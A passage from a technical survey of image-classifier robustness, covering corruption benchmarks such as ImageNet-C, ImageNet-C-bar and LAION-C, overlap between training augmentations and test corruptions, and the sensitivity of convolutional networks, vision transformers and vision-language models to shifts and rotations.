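| Contrast | 67.3 | 86.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0 | 85.7 |
| JPEG compression | 65.1 | 84.6 |
| Frost | 61.4 | 83.6 |
| Defocus blur | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Frosted glass blur | 59.0 | 82.9 |

These losses can't be compared with ResNet-50's larger loss of 37 points on ImageNet-C, because Liu and colleagues chose their own range of settings for each perturbation and averaged over it. The losses also depend on the task. On Food101, a set of photographs of dishes, CLIP lost 12.7 points under frost and DINO v2 lost 9.1.

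Accuracy fell roughly linearly as DivergenceRadius rose. A line fitted to half of the images predicted accuracy on the other half with little error. Computing the radius requires no labels, which makes it useful when labels are scarce. However, the perturbation with the largest radius isn't always the most harmful. For CLIP on ImageNet, defocus blur had the largest radius, but frosted glass blur reduced accuracy more. A small radius also doesn't guarantee a useful model, since a network that gave every image the same embedding would have a radius of 0 but couldn't distinguish between classes.

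## When the test corruptions already occur in the training data

A classifier may do well on noisy images because it is robust to unfamiliar changes in general, or because it was trained on noisy images. ImageNet-C scores don't distinguish between the two. In 2019 it was easy to keep the test corruptions out of the training data, because most classifiers were trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. It is much harder now that developers deliberately alter training images and collect them from the whole web.

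### Practice with one corruption

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested how well training on one distortion carries over to others. They grouped ImageNet images into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair, and trained a separate copy of ResNet-50 on each of several distortions. Each copy beat human observers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. Uniform noise adds a random number within fixed bounds to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look much the same to people, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

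Training on a wider range of distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out a different one of the two noise types each time. Both networks learned all eight distortions, but their accuracy on the missing noise was only 11% to 14%. Guessing would give 6.25%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored above 70%.

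Results for blur are more mixed. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took a VGG-16 network trained on sharp images and fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on a mixture of sharp and blurred images. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-ranked answers. Fine-tuning on strong defocus blur raised accuracy on that blur from 61.0% to 87.9% and on camera shake from 69.0% to 79.6%, but slightly reduced accuracy on horizontal motion blur, from 83.3% to 80.6%. Fine-tuning on camera shake instead improved all three, to 82.4% for defocus blur, 88.8% for camera shake and 88.5% for horizontal motion blur.

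The shapes of the blurs probably explain the difference. Defocus blur spreads each point of light into a disc, which has no direction, whereas motion blur draws it out into a line. The simulated camera shake followed 100 different random paths, so a network trained on it learned from images smeared in many directions. Training on one corruption can therefore help with another if the two are similar enough, though the noise results suggest that people don't always judge that similarity well.

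### Measuring the overlap

Developers often train on altered copies of their images, which is called data augmentation. Before testing on ImageNet-C, they usually remove any augmentation that is also a test corruption. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed why this may not be enough. They trained networks on images made by overlaying several shifted or otherwise moved copies of a photograph. The networks became much better at recognising motion-blurred images, although none of the training images had motion blur. Overlaid copies slightly out of line look a lot like motion blur.

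To measure this kind of similarity, Mintun and colleagues used the last internal layer of a classifier trained without special augmentations. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers that this layer produces for image $x$, they describe an alteration $t$ by the average change it causes:

$$v(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\phi(t(x)) - \phi(x)\right]$$

The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

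$$\text{MSD} = \min_{a \in A} \left\| v(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[v(c)\right] \right\|_2$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the alterations that the method produces (100,000 in their experiments) and the average runs over random versions of the corruption. MSD stands for minimal sample distance. It is small if even one of the sampled alterations comes close to the corruption.

The minimum distance predicts error better than the average here because networks can learn to handle a corruption from very few examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was almost zero. An average distance would have grown steadily as that share fell, so it would have wrongly predicted a rise in errors.

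They checked the measure on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes, by training a network with each of the $2^9 = 512$ possible combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 test corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks whose training came closer to a corruption generally made fewer mistakes on it. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it already varies so much in ordinary photographs.

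### ImageNet-C-bar

Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar ($\bar{C}$), a test with less overlap. They wrote 30 new corruptions and selected the ten farthest from those in ImageNet-C, using a related distance that compares averages. The ten include sparkles, checkerboard patterns that block out parts of the image, waves spreading from a centre, and several unusual kinds of noise. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained network made about as many mistakes on the new test as on ImageNet-C.

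The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 networks. The last column shows how much of each method's improvement on ImageNet-C, compared with ordinary training, remains on the new corruptions.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
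| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, and it loses nearly all of its advantage on the new test. AugMix combines a variety of alterations and keeps more than half. (The last row comes from a ready-made network with other training settings, so its comparison with ordinary training is less exact.)

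ImageNet-C-bar does not seem to be simply harder than ImageNet-C, judging by the error under ordinary training and the results for five other networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation. Those five networks' errors did not rise consistently from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C-bar, and the error of one small vision transformer fell from 44.5% to 41.1%.

However, its scores, like ImageNet-C's, depend on which corruptions it includes. Without blue sample noise and the checkerboard, the error would be 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, against 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix would still have a small advantage, at 54.3%.

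Improvements on ImageNet-C do not always carry over to ImageNet-C-bar. When Yang and colleagues added their filter-selection method to AugMix, mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but rose from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar. Adding the method to an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and 1.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar.

### Why practice with noise can make fog harder

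Augmentation can also make a classifier worse at some corruptions. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain this by treating an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies are fine detail. Ordinary photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so a larger share of its energy is in fine detail. Fog and loss of contrast mostly change the low frequencies.

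For a corruption $c$, their measure of the high-frequency share is

$$\frac{\left\|H(c(x) - x)\right\|^2}{\left\|c(x) - x\right\|^2}$$

where $H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. The difference $c(x) - x$ is whatever the corruption added or took away, so the fraction is near 1 if the corruption alters only fine detail and near 0 if it alters only broad shading.

A network that trains on noisy images learns to pay less attention to fine detail, because the noise has made it unreliable. It depends more on broad shading instead, and this is what fog disturbs. Yin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in three ways and tested it on 12 of ImageNet-C's corruptions:

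| Test images | Ordinary training, accuracy (%) | Training with Gaussian noise, accuracy (%) | AutoAugment, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 58.0 |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 50.7 |
| JPEG compression | 66.3 | 70.0 | 68.9 |
| Brightness | 69.8 | 66.9 | 74.1 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 56.6 |
| **Average of 12 corruptions** | 50.9 | 57.4 | 58.8 |

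Training with noise raises average accuracy across the 12 corruptions by 6.5 points, but almost all of that gain comes from the three that are noise, where accuracy rises by about 25 points each. The average gain on the other nine is only about a quarter of a point, because improvements on blur and compression barely make up for losses on fog, contrast and brightness.

Another experiment, with no noise in training, supports the explanation. Yin and colleagues filtered fine detail out of every image before it reached the network. Accuracy on frosted glass blur rose to 60.0%, and accuracy on fog fell to 40.3%.

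Training on patterns with the same frequencies as a corruption doesn't always help with that corruption. When Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on random patterns with the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore fine detail with little loss of accuracy but needs the low frequencies, which carry most of the information in a photograph. Frequency is therefore more useful for predicting the effects of noise training than for deciding how to train for fog.

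AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of alterations, improved accuracy on 11 of the 12 corruptions even after the researchers removed its brightness and contrast changes. A more varied mixture seems more likely to include an alteration that resembles the test corruption.

### LAION-C

Web-scale training sets already include corrupted images, because people upload blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. LAION-400M, for example, contains about 400 million captioned images gathered from the web with little filtering. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution (OOD), or unlike the training images, for models trained on such collections. They propose a replacement benchmark and give three kinds of evidence that its corruptions are less familiar to these models.

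They first searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar-looking images. This shows that LAION contains such images, but not how common they are.

Li and colleagues also compared the difficulty of LAION-C with that of a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. Models do almost uniformly well on the ImageNet-C version, but their scores on LAION-C are lower and far more spread out. This is weak evidence that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar, because the researchers set the strongest level of each so that either people or the vision transformer ViT-B would do no better than guessing. The lower scores may instead reflect how little of the object is left to see.

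The third comparison uses the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. Like KID in the previous section, it compares whole collections by their features, here through the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \text{tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Using features from a CLIP model, Li and colleagues found that LAION-C is farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is, with distances of about 70 and about 40. But a distance between whole collections can't show whether any particular distortion is absent from the web.

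The benchmark has six distortions at five levels each:

- Mosaic: replaces each tile of a grid with another picture of similar average colour
- Glitched: shifts strips of the image sideways and separates the colour channels
- Vertical lines: redraws the image as short, bent line segments
- Geometric shapes: covers it with 150 to 1,000 overlapping shapes
- Stickers: pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs
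- Luminance checkerboard: brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid

Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, including dog, boat and fruit, and chose 273 images for each. They applied six distortions at five levels each, which produced 131,040 test images. They tested 58 vision models, and also ran two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a subset of the images.

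For comparison, 19 people completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. High scores earned a small bonus. Each person worked on two of the six distortions, so only about six people saw each distortion.

| Distortion | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | EVA-G (%) | EVA-02-L (%) | GPT-4o (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
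|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 18.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 23.4 |
| **Average** | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 19.9 |

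Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people, who were far ahead in 2018. The "best person" is a composite of the top human score on each distortion, so it is a demanding standard, but the two EVA models still have higher averages. Their lead comes almost entirely from the last three distortions in the table. On the first three, the best people and the best models have similar scores, and a person has the top score on two.

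Training may also have prepared the models for this test. At the highest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues suggest that models cope with this partly because of masked image modelling, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images. If so, the models had already been trained on images with missing parts, though not on the stickers themselves. Li and colleagues also suspect that models use whatever background remains visible. People and models made mistakes on largely different images, which is consistent with their using different cues.

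To check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify them, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with LAION-C's six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so the benchmark is largely solvable. The experiment also confirms that a developer could raise a model's LAION-C score by training it on these distortions, which Li and colleagues ask people not to do except for analysis.

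Scores on the 16-class version of ImageNet-C are "saturated", meaning too close to the maximum to separate good models. In this version, mistaking one breed of dog for another doesn't count as an error. The full 1,000-class version leaves more room for improvement, as ConvNeXt-base's error of roughly 42% in the previous section shows. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on the full version, its rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. If there are no ties, about 83% of pairs of models are in the same order on both benchmarks.

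Other work has since used LAION-C. For example, *Back to Source* (2026) uses its distortions to test models that keep adapting after training.

### Familiar conditions or artificial ones

It is hard to find test corruptions that are both common in practice and absent from the training data. If cameras, weather or file formats really produce a corruption, pictures with it are probably on the web and therefore in the training data. A corruption that is missing from the web is likely to be very rare. Li and colleagues accept this and make the distortions in LAION-C deliberately artificial, as a stand-in for surprises that nobody can list in advance. That aim is reasonable, since people can recognise things through a shower of confetti even if they have never seen one before, an example from Geirhos and colleagues. But a high score on mosaics and stickers is only indirect evidence of how a classifier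 will handle the next real surprise, and Li and colleagues did not test that link.

For many purposes, it's fine for a classifier to have trained on the same kinds of corruption used to test it. Suppose a camera on a foggy beach has to report what sports equipment people are carrying. Its owner wants the classifier to have trained on plenty of foggy images, and the most useful test is on new photographs with the same sort of fog. The owner doesn't need the classifier to handle conditions it will never encounter. Vasiljevic and colleagues had a similar practical aim. They recommended adding blurred images to the training set because working cameras produce them.

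Training on foggy images does, however, weaken the inference from accuracy in fog to general robustness. The beach camera may do well in fog but fail in the glare of a low sun. Even the prediction that it will do well in fog is reliable only if the fog in the test resembles the fog on the beach.

### Checking for overlap

A tester can begin by listing the pretraining dataset and every augmentation used in training. An augmentation can resemble a test corruption even when their names differ. For example, AutoAugment has no operation called "defocus blur", but Mintun and colleagues found that some of its alterations come close to it. A distance such as MSD can detect these matches.

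Keeping some corruptions out of development entirely also helps. Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to training examples and corruptions to test examples. By this comparison, ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples, and a developer who keeps adjusting a method to improve the score can easily overfit to them. Mintun and colleagues recommend tuning on one set of corruptions and using a dissimilar set for the final test.

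The corruptions held out for testing have to differ in kind from those used in training. Yin and colleagues trained networks on nearly all of the CIFAR-10 corruptions except the one they were testing. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54% to 90% without training on it, but the training did include shot noise and speckle noise. *BIRD* (2025), a study of how to pass robustness from one model to another, trains the first model on ImageNet-C's main corruptions and tests the second on the four extra ones, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur. Mintun and colleagues consider those four too similar to the main set to serve as a held-out test. Leaving every kind of noise, or every kind of blur, out of training would make the test stricter.

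For models trained on web images, the most informative check is to train comparable models on collections whose contents are known, as researchers have done for drawings and paintings. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed the training images most similar to a test set of sketches and retrained CLIP. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, but many other sketches and paintings were still in the training set, so the small drop did not show that exposure matters little. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore trained CLIP on 57 million images that a classifier had identified as natural. This version did much worse on drawings and other renditions, which suggests that removing near-copies of the test images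 had left most of the relevant training images in place.

The evidence for LAION-C does not include a comparable experiment with blur, noise and compression, so the high ImageNet-C scores of web-trained models still have two possible explanations. Li and colleagues emphasise exposure to these corruptions during training, while *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) credits the richer features that models learn from large collections. Researchers could separate these explanations by training two models on equally large samples of a web collection, one drawn after filtering out the corrupted images, and comparing their losses on ImageNet-C.

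## Testing with rotations, shifts and changes of size

Unlike most of ImageNet-C's corruptions, which change a photograph's colours, spatial transformations move its contents. Developers usually crop training photographs at random, which exposes classifiers to small shifts and changes of size. Even so, moving a photograph by one pixel can change a classifier's answer, and its accuracy can fall by more than half when testers search modest rotations and shifts for ones that cause errors.

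### How to move an image

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate an image by an angle $\theta$ around its centre and then shift it by $(\delta u, \delta v)$ pixels. If $(u, v)$ is a pixel's position measured from the centre, its new position $(u', v')$ is given by

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

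A rotation by 30 degrees followed by a shift of (24, 0) moves the pixel at (100, 0) to (110.6, 50). To change the size as well, the tester first multiplies $u$ and $v$ by a scale factor.

Since 110.6 is not a whole number, the program has to interpolate. It usually works backwards, finding the point in the old image that corresponds to each pixel of the new one. If that point lies a fraction $a$ of the way from column $i$ to the next and a fraction $b$ of the way from row $j$ to the next, bilinear interpolation gives the new pixel the value

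$$(1-a)(1-b)\,x_{i,j} + a(1-b)\,x_{i+1,j} + (1-a)b\,x_{i,j+1} + ab\,x_{i+1,j+1}$$

This weighted average of four neighbours softens fine detail, so a rotation test also blurs the image slightly. A tester can check how much the blur matters by rotating an image and then rotating it back. Shifts by whole pixels don't need interpolation.

The edges are harder to deal with. Shifting a 299-pixel-wide square image by 24 pixels both sideways and downwards pushes about 15% of it out of the frame and leaves an empty strip along two sides. The tester can fill the strip with black, reflect the image at its border, or use a circular shift, in which pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other. The tester can also move a cropping window within a larger photograph, so that real content enters the frame. Enlarging the canvas keeps the whole picture, but everything in it becomes smaller when the classifier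 shrinks the image to its usual input size.

### Why a shift by one pixel can change the answer

Shifting a picture can change a convolutional network's final output because the network repeatedly discards some of its filters' outputs to save computation, as Azulay and Weiss explain in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018). Without this discarding, shifting the picture should only shift the filters' outputs, since the network slides the same small filters across the whole picture. Many networks end by averaging these outputs over all positions, and the average should then not depend on where things are.

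*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example with a single row of eight values. Max-pooling, a common step, divides the row into pairs and keeps the larger value of each pair.

| Step | Original row | Row shifted left by one place |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Max-pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Max-pooling with blur | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

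The shift changes which values form a pair, so the total after ordinary max-pooling doubles from 2 to 4. A shift by two places would have kept the pairs together. A deep network repeats such downsampling steps, so only shifts by a multiple of their combined downsampling factor are sure to leave the result unchanged. Azulay and Weiss put this factor at 60 for the network InceptionResNetV2, so exact invariance holds for only about one in 3,600 possible shifts.

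The last row of the table shows Zhang's remedy. Max-pooling is the same as taking the larger of two neighbours at all eight positions, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 if the row wraps around, and then discarding every second value. Zhang blurs the row between these two steps, replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Signal engineers call this anti-aliasing. The two results are now much closer, and both add up to 3.

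Azulay and Weiss show when the total stays the same. Let $r(x)$ be a filter's output at position $x$, and let $x_i$ be the positions that the network keeps. If the output is smooth enough to reconstruct from the kept values with some set of weights $B$, then

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x - x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i)$$

where $K$ is a constant. A shift doesn't change the sum on the left (apart from effects at the edges), so it can't change the sum over the kept values either.

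However, this holds only until the next nonlinear step. If the network then sets every value below 0.8 to zero, the original row becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, and the shifted row becomes all zeros. Blurring therefore makes a network less sensitive to shifts but cannot guarantee that its answer stays the same.

### How often answers change

Azulay and Weiss tested ready-made networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cut a random square from each photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and repeated this with the square moved diagonally by one pixel. In another, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background 224 pixels wide, and moved it by one pixel. For two versions of ResNet-50 from different software packages, the one-pixel move changed the top answer on 6% and 14% of the crops, and on 20% and 29% of the shrunken photographs.

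The finding that a one-pixel shift can change up to 30% of answers comes from unusually small pictures with wide borders. When the pictures nearly filled the frame, the rate fell to about 10%. Filling the border with colours from the photograph instead of black did not solve the problem.

The networks' training explains much of this difference. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill much of the frame with it. Nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers, for instance, appear in centred close-ups. Random cropping trains a network to handle shifts of pictures like these, but this doesn't generalise well to other pictures. Azulay and Weiss measured how closely each test photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical,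 even with ordinary crops.

Zhang measured how often a network gives the same answer to two randomly shifted crops of the same photograph. Anti-aliasing raised ResNet-50's consistency on this test from 89.2% to 91.3%, and its ordinary accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. Doubling the number of layers instead improved consistency by only 0.6 points. But when Azulay and Weiss tested anti-aliased networks on small pictures with black borders, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the answers.

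Azulay and Weiss achieved complete shift invariance on the tiny images of CIFAR-10 by training a network that never discards any outputs. It was about as accurate as a similar ordinary network, but larger images would require too much computation. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) presents a less computationally demanding method, which changes the rule for choosing which values to keep and gives perfect invariance without blurring. Its consistency tests use circular shifts. When a real camera moves, new content enters at the edge of the picture, and no rule for discarding values can then guarantee the same answer.

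### Searching for the worst rotation and shift

A one-pixel test applies the same small change to every image. Engstrom and colleagues instead looked for the most harmful change to each image. Their threat model, the stated set of changes that a search may make and what it may know about the classifier, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size in each direction. This meant 3 pixels for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet. They filled empty areas with black and compared three kinds of search:

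- Gradient search starts from a random rotation and shift and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error. It needs access to the network's internal calculations.
- Worst-of-$k$ tries $k$ random combinations and keeps the one on which the network does worst.
- Grid search tries every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, which makes $5 \times 5 \times 31 = 775$ versions of each image.

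A full grid requires 38.75 million classifications for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, about ten times as many as ImageNet-C, and 7.75 million for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The tester can save time by moving on to the next image as soon as the classifier gets one version wrong.

The networks in the table had standard training. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
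|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

The grid results are the robust accuracies, but they are still upper bounds because the grid is coarse. On ImageNet its steps are 12 pixels and 2 degrees, so it skips nearly all the one-pixel shifts that Azulay and Weiss found to matter. A grid of rotations alone reduced ImageNet accuracy to 45.0%, compared with 60.4% for a grid of shifts alone.

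The table also shows that failures are concentrated on certain images. On ImageNet, the classifier got 47.8% of images right on all ten random tries. If each try had an independent 63.4% chance of being correct, that figure would be only about 1%. The classifier gets many photographs right under nearly every rotation and shift, but gets others wrong under a large share of them.

### Why gradient search fails

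On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, 200 steps of gradient search did no better than a single random try. A tester who relied on gradient search would have reported a robust accuracy of 63% on ImageNet, twice the figure from grid search. This is surprising because gradient search is the standard method for finding harmful changes to pixel values.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the network's error against the angle and the shift and found many low peaks. Gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if the network still gives the right answer at that point. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction to follow. For changes to pixel values, earlier researchers had found that the peaks tend to be of similar height, so it matters little which one the search reaches. A search over pixel values can also move in thousands of directions, whereas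 a rotation and shift has only three numbers to adjust. Having so few numbers makes gradient search harder, but it also makes it feasible to test the whole range of combinations.

Attacks that move each pixel separately fall between these extremes. Engstrom and colleagues describe one by Xiao and others (2018), which keeps neighbouring displacements similar so that the picture bends smoothly, and uses gradients to find displacements that make the network fail. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 100,352 numbers to adjust, two for each pixel, which is too many for a grid search. ImageNet-C's elastic transformation also bends images, but it does so at random, without using the classifier.

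Training a network to resist small changes to pixel values did not make it robust to rotations and shifts. Its accuracy under grid search was 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on MNIST, compared with 2.8% and 26.0% for a standard network. Even a small shift can change individual pixel values by much more than this training allows. If the white edge of a surfboard moves by one pixel, some values change from dark blue to white, a difference of perhaps 200 on the scale from 0 to 255. A typical pixel-value budget allows a change of about 8, so the training never includes anything like a shift. When Engstrom and colleagues combined both kinds of attack, the total loss of accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

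### Remedies and the problem of borders

Engstrom and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the errors caused by rotations and shifts. The first was to train networks on randomly rotated and shifted images. The second was worst-of-10 training, which tests ten random versions of each training image and learns from the one with the highest error. This takes about six times as long as standard training. The third method does not change training. The network classifies several slightly rotated and shifted copies of the test image, and the most frequent answer becomes the prediction.

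| Training of the ImageNet network | Unaltered images (%) | Grid search (%) | Grid search, with voting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76 | 31 | 40 |
| Random changes, up to 30 degrees | 66 | 33 | 44 |
| Random changes, up to 40 degrees | 66 | 34 | 47 |
| Worst of 10, up to 30 degrees | 76 | 53 | 56 |
| Worst of 10, up to 40 degrees | 75 | 50 | 56 |

Training on random changes lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten points and raised accuracy under grid search by only two or three. Accuracy on random rotations and shifts rose more, from 63% to 69% or slightly less, so a test with random changes alone would have made this training look more successful than it was. Under grid search, worst-of-10 training with voting reached 56%, against 34% for the best network with random training and no voting. The gains were much larger on the smaller images, from 26% to 98% on MNIST and from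 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10. But voting can lower accuracy on unaltered images, as it did for the standard CIFAR-10 network, from 93% to 80%.

The researchers checked whether some of the damage came from the black areas or from content pushed out of the frame. To keep all the content, they added a black margin around the images and trained new networks on these padded versions. Grid search still reduced accuracy from 92% to 7% on CIFAR-10 and from 74% to 15% on ImageNet, so the loss of content can't be the main cause.

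The way of filling the edges did matter. The next table shows accuracy under grid search for CIFAR-10 networks trained on random rotations and shifts:

| Fill used in training | Tested with black fill (%) | Tested with mirrored fill (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.9 | 40.6 |
| Mirrored | 41.5 | 54.0 |
| Either, at random | 57.0 | 52.6 |

When a network trained on images with black corners was tested with reflections in the corners instead, its accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. Its robustness therefore depended partly on the kind of border used in training. A tester can check for this dependence by repeating the test with a fill that the developer did not use.

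### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Cutting at fixed intervals is another kind of sampling. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch, so we have no reason to expect a transformer to be exactly invariant to shifts. Most vision-language models, which answer questions about images, contain a vision transformer.

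Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, gave these models 27 altered versions of each image, including eight sideways circular shifts of 4 to 16 pixels and rotations by 30 degrees in either direction. They enlarged the canvas for the rotations so nothing was cut off. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran a similar test on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. In the table, "answers" is the share of altered versions that changed the answer, and "images" is the share of images for which at least one version changed the answer.

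| Model | Shifts, answers (%) | Shifts, images (%) | Rotations, answers (%) | Rotations, images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 19 | 8 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 17 | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 | 17 | 8 | 17 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5 | 14 | 16 | 27 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6 | 17 | 12 | 17 |

The figures in the image columns depend on how many versions of each image the tester tries. GPT-4o changed its answer at the same rate per version under shifts and rotations, but its image figure is higher for shifts (19% against 15%) because it had eight chances to change its answer under shifts and only two under rotations. The rows aren't fully comparable either, since Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the two commercial models on only 560 images and Wani and colleagues used a different set of questions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also well behind today's strongest models. Anyone repeating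 the test on a current commercial model should first submit the unaltered image several times, because these services can give different answers to identical requests.

In Wani and colleagues' test, shifts turned 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct, so accuracy hardly changed even though the model was unstable. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that stable answers were more often correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 88% of the questions where no visual change altered its answer, compared with 79% of all questions. Larger models don't seem to be more stable. Those that Wani and colleagues tested were more accurate than the small ones but at least as sensitive.

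When a model answers questions about images, it is also harder to tell whether a rotation preserves the label. A large rotation may change the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" but not to "Is the man wearing a gray suit?" Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model sort questions into these two groups, then rotated the images through a full circle in 30-degree steps. Answers changed more often in the first group, as expected, but a considerable number also changed in the second. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify the rotation, a task that a perfectly rotation-invariant model would fail.

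The same problem affects mirror images. In *VLM-RobustBench*, turning the image upside down lowered nine models' scores on MMBench by an average of 10.3 points, and swapping left and right lowered them by 6.9. Some of the answers marked wrong may be correct, because a flip can change the answer to a question such as which object is on the left. Changes that resample the image lowered scores more. The "upsample" change lowered them by 26 to 34 points at its highest setting, while the strongest JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point. The researchers suspect that resampling disturbs the patterns within patches that the models learned in training.

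### Moving the object instead of the frame

These rotations and shifts move the whole image, so the surfboard stays under the person's arm with the sea behind it. A classifier that outputs "surfboard" because it detects a beach could therefore pass every test described so far.

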